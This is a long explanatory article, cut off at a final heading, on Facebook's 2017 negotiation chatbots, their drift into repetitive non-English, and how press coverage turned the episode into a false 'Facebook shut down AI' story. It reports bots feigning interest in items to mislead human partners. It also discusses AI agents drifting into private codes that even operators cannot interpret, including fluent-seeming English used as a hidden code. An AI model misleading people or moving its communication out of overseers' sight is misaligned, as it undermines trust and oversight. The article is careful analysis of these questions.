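# Fast Company's 2017 Article "AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand" and the False Story That Facebook Shut Down an AI

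## What was Facebook's experiment, and why did the bots stop using normal English?

In 2017 researchers at Facebook AI Research (FAIR), the AI lab of the company now called Meta, trained chatbots to bargain over small sets of objects, both with each other and with people. In some early runs the bots' messages drifted from English into strings such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". On July 14, 2017 the magazine Fast Company published an article about this by Mark Wilson, "AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand", and within about two weeks other outlets were falsely reporting that Facebook had shut down an AI in alarm. The experiment was fairly ordinary dialogue research. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) described it in full a month before Wilson's article, and Facebook summarised it in a blog post on June 14.

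### The negotiation game

Two players see the same pool of five to seven items (books, hats or balls) and have to divide it between them by typing messages. Each player has a different private list of what each kind of item is worth. When one player signals that they have a deal, both separately record who gets what, and each scores the total value of the items it gets.

Lewis and colleagues generated the values at random within three limits. The whole pool is worth exactly 10 points to each player, every item is worth something to at least one of them, and some items are worth something to both, so the two cannot both score 10. Both players score zero if the negotiation ends without a deal, which the rules allow after ten turns, or if they record different splits.

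The sample pool in Facebook's post was two books, one hat and three balls. Suppose that for Bot A a book is worth 1 point, the hat 2 and each ball 2, while for Bot B a book is worth 3, the hat 4 and a ball nothing. Both lists add up to 10 over the whole pool. There are 24 ways to divide these items, including the following:

| Split | Bot A scores | Bot B scores |
|---|---|---|
| A takes the balls; B takes the books and the hat | 6 | 10 |
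| A takes the balls and one book; B takes one book and the hat | 7 | 7 |
| A takes the balls and the hat; B takes the books | 8 | 6 |
| A takes the books and the hat; B takes the balls | 4 | 0 |
| No deal, or the two bots record different splits | 0 | 0 |

The last of the four deals is bad for both sides because it leaves the balls with Bot B, which has no use for them. Bot B's list shows that this deal would give it nothing, but Bot A has no access to that list. Bot A has to learn from the messages that the balls are worthless to Bot B, so the game tests language as well as arithmetic.

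### Imitation first, then points

The first of two training stages was supervised learning, in which a program learns to imitate examples. To get examples, the researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, 15 cents per dialogue to play the game against each other, with a 5-cent bonus for a maximum score. This produced 5,808 dialogues, which averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words. In 80.1% of them, the players reached an agreement. In one, a worker asked for the books and the hats and offered the ball, the other asked for a book too, and they agreed on a deal worth 8 points to one and 4 to the other.

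The team turned each dialogue into two training examples, one from each worker's side. They then trained a neural network to predict the conversation word by word, given that side's items and values. Another part of the network learned to predict the final split from the conversation. Nobody labelled the sentences with their meanings.

The resulting bots wrote fluent English but bargained poorly, accepting offers too readily. A slide from Lewis's talk on the work, *Deal or No Deal?*, illustrated the problem with an opening bid of "I'll take everything" and the reply "Sounds good to me!"

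The second stage was therefore reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to raise a numerical score, the reward. Here the reward was the number of points that the bot won. Starting from the imitation model, Bot A went through 4,086 simulated conversations with a Bot B. After each one the program gave every word that Bot A had produced a credit, which in simplified form is

credit = γ^(T − t) × (r − μ)

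where r is Bot A's score in that conversation, μ is the running average of its earlier scores, T is the length of the dialogue and t is the position of the word. The discount γ was 0.95, so a word ten places before the end got about 60% of the credit of the last word. A positive credit makes the word more likely in similar circumstances, and a negative one makes it less likely.

### Why the English decayed

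Suppose the bots are again dividing two books, one hat and three balls, and Bot A's average so far is 5 points. Bot A produces "I'll take the balls and the hat, you can have the books." Bot B accepts, both record that split, and Bot A scores 8. Before the discount, each word of the sentence earns a credit of 8 − 5 = 3. If Bot A had instead produced "balls hat to me to me to me" and Bot B had accepted and recorded the same split, the score and credit would have been the same. The formula doesn't measure grammar or whether a person could follow the exchange. "There was no reward to sticking to English language," Batra told Fast Company, in a remark that the fact-checking site Snopes reproduced.

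A message still has to work on the other bot, because the bots score zero if their records of the deal don't match. If Bot B has learned only from human bargaining and never changes, human-sounding sentences are the most likely to get a usable response from it, so Bot A is indirectly rewarded for using English. If Bot B is also learning, that reward for English disappears. An odd phrase that happens to come before a good deal becomes more frequent in Bot A's output. Bot B's responses then shift towards whatever scores well after that phrase, which makes the phrase work better, and the next round of training strengthens it again.

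*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) explains more generally that a speaker and a listener that learn at the same time can settle into habits specific to that pair, which differ from anything humans would learn. Researchers call this language drift. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) describe it as a slow loss of the original language's syntax and meaning in bots trained only to succeed at the task. Drift doesn't involve secrecy, and it need not involve efficiency either, since a clumsy phrase survives as long as the deals that follow it are good.

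Lewis and colleagues mentioned the problem only briefly and used two remedies. First, they updated only Bot A during reinforcement learning and kept Bot B fixed as the imitation model, because updating both "led to divergence from human language". Second, after every four reinforcement updates, they made one supervised update on a batch of 16 examples from the human dialogues, which made Bot A's wording more like the humans'.

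The researchers had found the drift, explained it and corrected for it a month before Fast Company wrote about it. Both remedies are in a copy of the paper by Lewis and colleagues that the Internet Archive saved on June 14, 2017. Facebook's post of the same day also mentions both, and says the partner was fixed because two learning bots had "developed their own language for negotiating".

The correction was not perfect. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting sentences that people wrote, is one measure of how far the model has moved from human usage. It was 5.47 for the imitation bot and 5.86 after reinforcement learning with both remedies in place. Lewis and colleagues cautioned that this gap might reflect different bargaining decisions rather than worse English. Most people who later played against the bots did not notice that their partner was a machine.

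### How the finished bots did against people

The strongest version had one more component, which the team called dialogue rollouts. Before sending a message, the program generated 10 candidates, simulated the rest of the conversation 5 times for each, and sent the candidate with the best expected score. With rollouts and reinforcement learning together, the bot averaged 4.6 points against 4.2 for its human partners, counting failed negotiations as zero. It was the only version to outscore the people it played. (A bot with rollouts but no reinforcement learning earned more in absolute terms, 5.2 points, but its partners earned 5.4.)

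Only 57.2% of the strongest bot's dialogues with people ended in agreement, compared with 76.5% for the plain imitation bot. When the strongest bot did reach a deal, it outscored the person by 8.0 points to 7.1. Much of the trouble was that the bots tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. Lewis and colleagues found that this worked better on the imitation model than on people, who often preferred zero points to giving in. One of Lewis's slides shows a bot producing "I will take the balls and hat" four times in one negotiation. This stubbornness is a side effect of the first remedy, training against a fixed partner, which keeps the bot's language English but also lets the bot learn to exploit the partner's fixed weaknesses.

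### Reading the Bob and Alice transcript

The exchange that made the experiment famous is not in the paper. The Atlantic printed it on June 20, 2017, calling the bots Bob and Alice. Lewis included part of it in his slides on goal-based training, shortly before the slide listing the two remedies, which suggests that it came from training without them.

The exchange has twelve lines, six from each bot. Five of Bob's lines contain some mix of "i", "you" and "can", followed by "everything else" and a row of dots. The other is a single "i" and dots. Each of Alice's lines starts with "balls have", followed by "zero", "0" or "a ball", and then repeats "to me" seven or eight times.

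Batra's explanation was that repetition could work as counting. He told Fast Company that if he said "the" five times, the listener might think he wanted five copies of an item, and he compared this to the shorthand that human communities create. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026), a Fortune article for which Batra gave an interview, applies this idea to Bob's line "i i can i i i everything else", reading it as a proposal that Bob take three items and Alice the rest.

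This reading is plausible for Bob, whose number of "i"s does change from line to line. But the line in question has five, two before "can" and three after, so the reading needs a rule about which ones count. It fits Alice's lines badly, because she repeats "to me" about as often whatever Bob's message was, and eight repetitions are more than the number of items in any pool. Kahn also writes that the bots developed a private language because it was the most efficient way to negotiate. But Lewis and colleagues published no scores for the runs in which both bots learned, and twelve lines of this kind are not efficient compared with the human average of six or seven short turns.

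Better evidence that the messages had meaning comes from a Facebook spokesperson, who told Adrienne LaFrance of The Atlantic that conversations like this one sometimes still ended in successful deals. (The statement is in Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like*, a reprint of her article.) A deal requires both bots to record the same split, and with 24 possible splits, as in the example above, two bots choosing blindly would seldom match. Something must have coordinated them, but it need not have been the messages. Both bots could see the item counts, so a habit such as "the bot that speaks first gets the balls" would produce matching records without any exchange of information. The spokesperson also gave no success rate beyond "sometimes".

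A later experiment showed that bots can send repetitive messages and still complete deals without any meaning passing between them. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) adapted the Facebook game so that bots split peppers, cherries and strawberries and could send each other strings of arbitrary symbols. When each bot was rewarded for its own score, as in Facebook's experiment, most messages shrank to a single repeated symbol. A separate program trained to guess the bots' private values from the messages was right 21% of the time for one bot and 25% for the other, where chance was 20%. The pair still collected 75% of the points available to them jointly, about the same as bots with no means of communication (77%). When the two bots shared one reward, the program guessed one bot's values with 81% accuracy. The comparison with Facebook's bots is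 loose, because these bots never knew any English and accepting an offer settled the split automatically.

LaFrance observed that Alice did not seem to move from its original position. She consulted the linguist Mark Liberman of the University of Pennsylvania, who published his full answers on the linguistics blog Language Log in a post titled *balls have zero to me to me to me to me to*. He said it was apparently reasonable to call the bots' system a language in the everyday sense, since people already call ones and zeros "machine language". Asked whether it was like a new kind of human language, he answered, "Probably not, though there's not enough information available to tell." It existed only as text, and he saw no clear sign of the word, phrase and sentence structure that human languages have. He expected it to be short-lived, calling it "a sort of PR stunt built on an experimental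 accident". He also found the lines strikingly similar to what Google Translate produced at the time from nonsensical input, "and for good reasons". That comparison suggests that the repeated "to me" is a familiar fault of neural text generators and doesn't need to be translated.

The Atlantic printed the messages without the items, the two lists of values or the recorded split, and Lewis's slides also omit this information. If balls were worth nothing to Alice, "balls have zero to me" could be a true report of its values. If they were worth a lot, the same words could be a demand or meaningless. Readers also cannot tell whether the negotiation ended in a deal. Even with the missing information, one dialogue would not be enough, because a test like the one Cao and colleagues ran needs many conversations from the same pair of bots to see whether the wording changes when the values do.

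### Invented codes and language drift in other research

Researchers were already studying bots that invent codes, and in most of that work the code was the goal. Mordatch and Abbeel had posted one such study, *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, in March 2017. Their agents moved around a simulated two-dimensional space, shared one reward, and could emit up to 20 symbols with no preset meaning. During training, the agents began to use separate symbols for places, actions and individual agents, and to combine them. They usually sent the symbol for "go" first, because the listener could then start moving before it received the destination.

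Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) were more sceptical in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*. Batra co-wrote the paper, which came out in the same month as Facebook's. One bot saw an object with a colour, a shape and a style, and the other had to find out two of these by asking. The pairs learned to do this almost perfectly in training. With a large vocabulary, however, they assigned a code to each whole object, and their success rate fell to 25.6% on new objects. Consistent symbols for single properties such as "blue" appeared only after the researchers limited the answering bot to four symbols and removed its memory of earlier rounds.

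In both studies, the researchers could say what each symbol meant, but Facebook published no such key for Bob and Alice. The agents in those studies also built their code from nothing, whereas Facebook's bots began with serviceable English and drifted away from it.

Research on drift, the second process, grew over the following years, and *Deal or No Deal?* became a standard reference. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of the field, lists its method of training against a frozen partner among the established ones. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) cited *Deal or No Deal?* as a case in which reinforcement learning makes sentences ungrammatical. In the 2018 system, reinforcement learning chose only the move, such as proposing a price of $50, and a separate component found a human-written sentence to express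 it.

Grammar proved easier to preserve than meaning. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) reports that training on reward alone led to flat, repetitive word use, much like Alice's. Adding a bonus for fluent-looking text reduced the drift, but the words no longer reliably kept their meanings. A bot can therefore produce passable English while using it as a private code, which would be harder to spot than "to me to me to me".

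Large language models, which are first trained on far more human text than 5,808 short dialogues, have shown a milder effect in at least one similar test. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), models practised a partly competitive negotiation game against themselves. Their dialogues grew shorter and their vocabulary shrank as training went on, but they still performed well with human partners.

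## What did the Fast Company article say, and how accurate was it?

Wilson (2017) published his article on July 14 in Co.Design, the design section of Fast Company. By the next morning readers were arguing about it in a MetaFilter thread that used his full headline as its title, *AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?* (2017). The thread also quotes the line below the headline, which said Facebook researchers had realised their bots were "chattering in a new language. Then they stopped it." The article's web address instead contains the words "its own perfect languages, should we let it".

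Wilson asked whether people should let AI systems develop their own dialects and answered "maybe". He spent much of the article on possible benefits and never proposed a ban. Most of what he reported about Facebook came from two of its researchers and was right, but he described the technique wrongly, and the published results did not support his praise for the software. The Atlantic had printed the bots' strange exchange more than three weeks before his article appeared.

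### The story as Wilson told it

Wilson began by quoting one line from each bot, Bob's "I can can I I everything else" and Alice's string of "to me"s. He granted that this looked like nonsense but said it came from "what might be the most sophisticated negotiation software on the planet". He wrote that the software had evolved to get the best possible deal faster and more efficiently than his readers ever could, and perhaps with "hidden nuance". Snopes reproduced this opening at length.

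Wilson called the contest between the bots a "generative adversarial network". He wrote that they started out in "plain old English", until the researchers realised that they had "made a mistake in programming". He quoted Dhruv Batra, the Georgia Tech researcher visiting FAIR, on the missing reward for English and its effect: "Agents will drift off understandable language and invent codewords for themselves." Batra compared this to human shorthand, and Wilson compared it to the jargon of pork belly traders at the Mercantile Exchange. Simanaitis picked out the comparison with traders in *ARE YOU (STILL NOT) TALKING TO ME?*, a blog post about the article.

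In the article, Wilson asked a narrower question than the one in his headline. He asked whether we should "allow AI to evolve its dialects for specific tasks", meaning tasks in which AIs speak to other AIs and "gossip out of our earshot". Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* (2017), a reader's summary from July 16, preserves the passage.

Wilson reported that Facebook had decided to require plain English from its bots, and Mike Lewis of FAIR told him why: "Our interest was having bots who could talk to people." The Indian fact-checking site BOOM quotes both passages. According to Slashdot's summary, Wilson also reported that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Apple all said they were more interested in AI that could talk to humans. Big Think's *Facebook Catches Two Chatbots Speaking Their Own Language* says only that these companies were concentrating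 on such bots.

### Efficient machines that nobody can follow

Wilson argued that machine languages might be more efficient and might help devices work together. He imagined iPhones, refrigerators and cars talking to each other "without a second thought". The Mary Sue's *Artificial Intelligence Invents New Language Humans Can’t Understand* explains that programs that could work out a common language would no longer need APIs, the fixed sets of commands through which one program uses another.

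The price, Wilson wrote, was that people "would have no clue what those machines were actually saying to one another". Batra told him, "It's important to remember, there aren't bilingual speakers of AI and human languages." Wilson added that people already have trouble seeing how complex AI systems think, and that conversations between AIs "would only make that problem worse". (These words are Wilson's own, although Slashdot's summary attributes them to one of the researchers.)

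Even so, it felt "short-sighted" to him to give up on software that could communicate with other software more efficiently. Batra gave a theoretical reason to expect such a gain. "It's perfectly possible for a special token to mean a very complicated thought," he said. A token is a word or symbol that a program handles as one unit. He thought people break ideas into simpler concepts because "we have a limit to cognition", and that a computer might not need to.

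The study Batra had co-written with Kottur and colleagues partly supports him. Its bots named properties separately only when their symbols and memory were tightly limited. But without those limits, they mostly failed on new objects. Breaking ideas into parts lets a listener understand combinations it has never come across, which helps machines as well as people with limited memories.

The idea of devices working together has a similar weakness, because a drifted language suits only the pair that developed it. If a refrigerator developed a code with one phone, that code wouldn't help it communicate with a car from another manufacturer. For all three to share a language, somebody would have to train them together or impose a common standard, and an API is already such a standard.

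But "no clue" was too strong, because Mordatch and Abbeel had worked out what their agents' symbols meant four months before Wilson's article. One MetaFilter reader also objected that people already cannot follow what two computers send each other over an encrypted connection. The comparison is only partly fair, because encryption hides messages from outsiders but the people who run the computers at either end can still recover them. When a language has drifted, even the operators can see every message and still not know what it means.

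Wilson acknowledged that the practical case was weak. He wondered whether servers might run more efficiently or algorithmic trading might speed up, but after talking to Facebook and various experts, he wrote, "I couldn't get a firm answer."

Wilson's most detailed example of a benefit came from a different kind of project, in which a researcher trained a neural network to create new colours and name them. It produced names such as "Sudden Pine" and "Clear Paste", the latter for a light green. The network did much better once the researcher put all the training data into lowercase. It also worked better with RGB values, which describe a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue, than with other numerical codes. Wilson concluded that the researcher had learned to speak "the computer's language". But a person chose that format and could read all of it, and no machines exchanged messages.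 The example is about preparing data, which an unnamed coder in the article calls "more art than science", so it has little bearing on whether bots should invent dialects.

### The Atlantic's two reports in June

Adrienne LaFrance had reported the drift in The Atlantic on June 15, 2017, one day after Facebook's blog post. Her article, *An Artificial Intelligence Developed Its Own Non-Human Language*, stated in its subheading that the bots had "made up their own way of communicating". She found the news in what she called "a buried line in a new Facebook report", a phrase that Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) quoted the next day.

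Her account of the cause was better than Wilson's in one respect. She told readers that the drift occurred when both bots were learning, and that the researchers responded by keeping one of them unchanged. Wilson explained the other half of the cause, which was that the bots were not rewarded for using English.

LaFrance's tone was no calmer than his. She called the bots' behaviour "an astonishing reminder of just how little we know", and recommended the film Blade Runner to anyone who didn't feel wonder and awe at it. Her article was already presenting the events at Facebook as momentous a month before Fast Company covered them.

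Her second report, *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like*, began with the reaction to the first. She wrote that many readers had responded with "trepidatious wonder", and asked on their behalf whether this was actually terrifying. She printed all twelve lines of the Bob and Alice transcript and compared it with cryptophasia, the private speech of some twins. Linguists, she noted, disagree about whether such speech is language or a babbling imitation of it. Facebook's researchers maintained that what their bots were doing was more like language.

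The report, which Nextgov reprinted, also describes other runs in which, after the researchers had adjusted the model, the bots stayed readable but learned bad negotiating strategies. Most later coverage left this out. LaFrance wrote that the reason for returning to English was that Facebook eventually wanted bots that could converse with its users, which is the same reason Lewis later gave Wilson.

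The Atlantic printed the transcript 24 days before Fast Company did. Language Log quoted The Atlantic's article on June 20 and gave that day as the article's date. Poetry Foundation's *'balls have zero to me to me...'* (2017), dated June 21, reproduced the exchange and said it had run in The Atlantic "yesterday".

Some later reports nevertheless credited Fast Company. IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment after chatbots start speaking* reported that Facebook had provided the chatter to Fast Company's design site. That may well be true, since Facebook could have given the same material to both Fast Company and The Atlantic. BOOM's timeline goes from Facebook's publications in mid-June to Wilson's article on July 14 and leaves out The Atlantic.

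The wording differs slightly between Wilson's text and The Atlantic. Bob's first line is "I can can I I everything else" in Wilson's text and "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of dots, in The Atlantic. Alice's reply differs only by a capital letter and a full stop.

Fast Company also showed the longer exchange as an image. Global News' *Facebook pulls plug on AI bots* refers to "a screen shot published by Fast Co. Design", and Simanaitis credited his illustrations to the same site. Global News and IBTimes UK both named Fast Company as their source but printed Bob's line with a single "can", probably because they copied it from the image. The second "can" in Wilson's text looks like a retyping error.

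### Checking the article against the research

Wilson's clearest technical error was applying the term "generative adversarial network" to Facebook's bots. In such a system, one neural network produces imitations of something, such as photographs of faces, while a second tries to tell them from real examples, and each improves by training against the other. Facebook's bots did not work this way, and neither had to detect fakes. The word "adversarial" does appear in the paper by Lewis and colleagues, but there it describes the competitive side of bargaining, which they discuss alongside the cooperative side.

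Other writers copied the mistake and sometimes made it worse. *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program* (McKay, 2017), a Gizmodo article correcting the shutdown story, still described the project as an effort to develop a generative adversarial network. Comic Sands' *When Two AIs Invented Their Own Negotiating Language, Humans Shut Them Down* presents the term as the researchers' name for the bots' tendency to invent languages.

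Wilson wrote that Facebook's system "might" be the most sophisticated negotiation software on the planet, then removed the doubt with "Because it is." Nothing in the paper supports this. Lewis and colleagues tested four versions of their own bot against the plain imitation version and against people, but not against another team's negotiating system. They made a much narrower claim, that to their knowledge theirs was the first system of its type to use reinforcement learning to get better results in dialogues with humans.

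The software was not faster than people either. The strongest version averaged 7.2 turns when it negotiated with humans, compared with 5.3 for the imitation bot, because it held out longer. Facebook's announcement said only that the best bot's performance "matched that of human negotiators" and that it got better deals about as often as worse ones. Bob and Alice, whose exchange apparently came from uncorrected training, were not the best bot.

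Wilson had better grounds for "hidden nuance", though not in the lines he quoted. Lewis and colleagues found that their bots sometimes pretended to want an item so that they could give it up later. In one dialogue, a bot and a human had to divide four books, two hats and a ball. Only the hats had value for the bot, at 5 points each. It first offered the human the ball and asked for everything else. When the human refused, the bot asked for just the hats and gave up the books as if this were a concession. It scored the full 10 points and the human scored 6. The human had also complained that the ball would bring in nothing, although it was worth 2 points. The whole exchange was in ordinary English, so bots did not need a private language to mislead someone.

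Wilson was right that researchers had seen similar behavior before. Lewis and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which bots invented languages. Ryan Lowe, a McGill University doctoral student and OpenAI intern, called it "a very general phenomenon" in The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) and said it was nothing to worry about. Wilson's "again, and again, and again" treats language drift and the invention of codes from scratch as the same thing, but for a general reader that is a small fault.

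Wilson also named the researchers he quoted and reported Lewis's actual reason for switching the bots back to English. Snopes found "nary a hint of dystopian fear-mongering" in the article, and McKay called it a "measured look" at the technology. Those descriptions fit Wilson's discussion of drawbacks and benefits better than they fit his opening or the headline.

"Mistake in programming" is one of the phrases that made a routine adjustment sound like an incident. The program rewarded points, as its designers had specified. They had left out something they turned out to need, which was a mistake in a loose sense, but researchers doing this kind of work normally try a reward, look at the result and change the set-up. Others repeated the claim in stronger terms. Global News attributed the "programming error" to Batra, and The Register, in an article mocking the panic, wrote that someone had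 found and fixed "a software bug".

"Then they stopped it" is true if "it" means the drift, which the researchers had already corrected. But "it" could equally mean the experiment or the bots, especially directly below a headline about whether to stop AI. Some readers still guessed a more ordinary explanation. On July 15, one suggested on MetaFilter that the researchers had probably ended the run because it had settled into an uninteresting state, "not because they were afraid of creating skynet", the hostile computer network in the Terminator films. Lewis's own explanation was in the body of the article, so people who read only the headline and the line below it would have missed it.

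## How did it become a story about Facebook shutting down an AI?

The earliest firmly dated report that Facebook's researchers had "shut down" their bots appeared on July 27, 2017, thirteen days after Wilson's article and six weeks after Facebook's own announcement. By August 1, news outlets in Britain, India and Australia were running the story. Many of the reports drew on one another, and comparing their wording shows roughly where the alarmist tone began.

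### June and mid-July: strange, but no shutdown

Some of the early coverage treated the drift as a curiosity. The Next Web's *Facebook’s AI accidentally created its own language* (June 19, 2017) said the bots were creating a language, "well, kinda", and called it "mostly gibberish". It did not mention anyone stopping anything. The page also has all twelve lines of the Bob and Alice transcript. If they were in the original article, The Next Web printed the exchange a day before The Atlantic, but according to a note on the page, the site later edited the article, so the lines may have been added then.

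Readers made the link to science fiction before most of the press did. When someone posted Wilson's article to MetaFilter on July 15, the first reply, two minutes later, was HAL 9000's "I'm afraid, Dave" speech from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the scene in which an astronaut disconnects a computer that has turned on its crew. Another reader repeated a "possibly apocryphal" story about two Furbys, the talking toys, which were left alone together and supposedly chattered so intently that the person running the experiment "got freaked out and abandoned it". The later shutdown story has almost the same plot. In a highly rated Slashdot comment the next day, a reader called bots with their own language "very likely a step toward Skynet". There is no evidence that reporters took the idea from either thread, and they could easily have thought of it themselves.

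### From "stopped it" to "panic"

The July 27 report, LAist's *A.I. Bots At Facebook Developed Their Own Language, Before Researchers Stopped Them*, was a single item in a list of links. It described the language as indecipherable to humans and continued: "The researchers shut it down. But was that the right decision?" This seems to condense Fast Company's headline and the line below it, replacing "stopped it" with "shut it down". The Mary Sue made a similar change as a joke, writing that Facebook "shut the robot revolution down before it could begin". Its article credits Fast Company but is undated, so it may predate LAist's.

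At about the same time, Digital Journal's *Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language* changed the story more seriously. The page is now undated and missing its first paragraph, but other sites copied it. One copy under the same title has July 27 in its web address, and EEJournal reproduced the opening, also under that title, on July 28, 2017. According to both, the researchers switched the system off because of "concerns we could lose control of AI". A third copy, *Researchers @ Facebook shut down AI that invented its own language* (2017), has a milder opening, in which they switched it off when they realised that the AI "was no longer using English". Digital Journal evidently changed its opening, though it is unclear from the copies which version came first.

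The rest of the article doesn't support the claim about losing control. It quotes Batra on codewords and credits Fast Company, but it leaves out Lewis's explanation that the team wanted bots that could talk to people. The only reason readers were given for the change was the false one in the alarming opening.

Other writers used dramatic language but still gave the real reason. *Researchers Pull Plug on AI After It Invents Own Language* (Macy, 2017), on the games site IGN, mentioned the Terminator films in its first sentence, then explained that the bots were supposed to use English and that programmers had "reworked the code" to make them do so. IFLScience's *Facebook AIs Develop Their Own Language That No Human Can Understand* (2017), also from July 28, opened with an AI "so good at its job that the plug was pulled". It ended by reporting that Facebook wanted the bots to speak English,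 and added that the researchers could never have kept up with an AI-generated language.

PC Gamer's *Facebook kills AI that invented its own language because English was slow* named Digital Journal as its source and went further. It said that the bots' unintelligible phrases had "spooked" the researchers and that the shutdown was "no laughing manner" to them. Its subheading was "Stopping a Skynet scenario before it begins." Near the end, the article also reported that Facebook wanted bots that could talk with people, which is enough to explain the shutdown without the researchers being frightened.

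The most extreme version of the story was BGR's *Facebook Engineers Panic, Pull Plug On AI*. BGR wrote that engineers "had no choice but to shut down the system" because they could not understand the bots. The article doesn't quote an engineer, and the word "panic" appears only in the headline. BGR also referred to "the events of this weekend". More people were reading about the bots that weekend, but nothing had happened at Facebook.

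### The chain behind the Indian reports

Fact-checkers at BOOM traced how the story reached Indian outlets. Most had taken it from IANS, an Indian news agency, which had cited a July 30 report in Tech Times. That report linked to a July 29 Inquisitr story, which had taken the bots' dialogue from Wilson's July 14 article. According to BOOM, Inquisitr and several other sites used the dialogue selectively to make the episode resemble the Skynet plot.

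Tech Times appears to have made the Skynet comparison in its headline. The article's web address, preserved in a forum post titled *AI Shut Down After it Invents its Own Language*, ends with the words "system shut down before it evolves into skynet". The Santiago Times ran an article that probably preserves the Tech Times text, since it contains a sentence that IANS quoted from Tech Times. According to that article, Facebook "had to pull the plug" because "things got out of hand", although the next sentence acknowledges that the AI "did not start shutting down computers worldwide or something of the sort".

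Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* shows how the agency interpreted this. It wrongly says that the bots created their language "from the scratch and without human input" and in doing so "defied the provided codes". The bots' words came from human negotiations, and they had no instruction to keep to normal English. The article quotes Musk and Zuckerberg but nobody who worked on the bots. It mentions what Facebook actually did in one odd sentence, which says the researchers shut the systems down "and then force them to speak to each other only in English".

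BOOM's chain leaves out one source, The Next Web's article of June 19. The Gadgets 360 text describes the bots as "incredibly crafty negotiators" that began "feigning interest in one item" as "a faux compromise". Those phrases come word for word from The Next Web's article, as do the claim about a language made "without human input" and one complete sentence that the text credits to "the report". The agency or one of its sources had evidently combined a light June article with a frightening July one.

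The combined text spread quickly. By July 31 Cramer (2017) had pasted it into a blog post, *Skynet Is Coming*. On August 1 the Metroplus section of The Hindu carried an agency item headed "Facebook's AI chatbots talk in their own language, get shut down". Other outlets drew directly on Tech Times. Scroll.in and Tracy's Daily Dot article, *Facebook shuts down AI after it invents its own creepy language*, both repeated that things "got out of hand".

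The chain explains much of the Indian coverage but not where the shutdown story began. In BOOM's timeline, the shutdown reports appeared between July 30 and August 1, but LAist, Digital Journal and IGN had all published theirs by July 28, before Inquisitr did.

### The British papers and the robotics professor

British national newspapers ran the story around July 31. The Independent's first version, reposted that day in Kirkpatrick (2017), *Facebook’s artificial intelligence robots shut down*, began "Facebook has shut down two artificial intelligences". The paper then amended the article. A copy dated August 1, Griffin (2017), *FB shuts down AI robots*, begins instead by saying that Facebook "abandoned an experiment", and ends with a note that the programs "were not doing the work required". The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017)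 lists the Mirror, the Sun and the Telegraph among the other papers that covered the story.

The Sun interviewed Kevin Warwick, a robotics professor, who called the episode an important milestone and said that "anyone who thinks this is not dangerous has got their head in the sand". A later blog post, *Ai Talk to Each Other Facebook Shutdown Communication* (2021), reproduces the start of the Sun's report, including these remarks, and IBTimes UK repeated more of the interview. Warwick worried about bots able to act physically, "particularly military bots". He told the Sun that the result could be lethal if one bot suggested an action in a private language and another agreed.

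His point about not knowing what the bots were telling each other was reasonable, since nobody had published a translation. But the danger he described depended on a weapon, and Facebook's bots could only exchange text and record how they divided the items. His warning about hypothetical military robots therefore became expert support for fears about a bargaining program.

On August 1 The Register collected examples of the coverage. The Sun asked "Are machines taking over?" and Australia's Seven News declared an "artificial intelligence emergency". BOOM lists two more headlines, "Did we humans just create Frankenstein?" from International Business Times and "Creepy Preview Of Our Potential Future" from Forbes.

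### Musk, Zuckerberg and the Terminator

On July 15, the day after Wilson's article appeared, Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was an existential risk and needed regulation before it was too late. He said that once people understood this, they would be "extremely afraid, as they should be". Snopes thought it was probably no coincidence that his warning and the chatbot story were both among July's top-trending news stories.

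On July 24, Mark Zuckerberg answered a question about Musk during a live broadcast on Facebook by describing people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" as "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied the next day that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". A report that Zuckerberg's own company had lost control of an AI was a natural follow-up to their dispute.

Several outlets linked the story to the dispute between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The agency text begins "Days after" Musk's remark about Zuckerberg and later places the incident "just days after a verbal spat". Scroll.in put it days after Musk's warning, and Tracy put it a few days after Zuckerberg's criticism. BGR suggested that Zuckerberg might now "change his tune a bit".

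This order of events is impossible. Facebook had described both the drift and the remedy on June 14, a month before Musk spoke to the governors and almost six weeks before the quarrel. Only the news coverage came after the quarrel. The agency text also contradicts itself, because further down it dates the researchers' discovery to June.

The quarrel helped the story spread more than it helped create it. The reports by LAist, Digital Journal, IGN and IFLScience already included the shutdown claim but don't mention the quarrel, which became prominent a few days later in the Tech Times and agency versions. It influenced at least one editorial decision. The readers' editor of The Hindu, who handles complaints about the paper's journalism, wrote that the Metroplus team thought the item deserved publication because it followed the public sparring between the two men.

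*Terminator 2* was also being re-released at the time. Macy ended his IGN report by recommending the new 4K Blu-ray. TechRadar's *Facebook chatbots creating their own language is not 'hasta la vista'* (2017) mentioned that the film was returning to cinemas that month in 3D, and observed that the tabloids had only just noticed a post from June. HotHardware illustrated *Facebook Shuts Down AI System* with a picture of a Terminator, which suggested that the bots had bodies and motives, when all there was to show was a few lines of repetitive text.

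### How much of this was Fast Company's doing?

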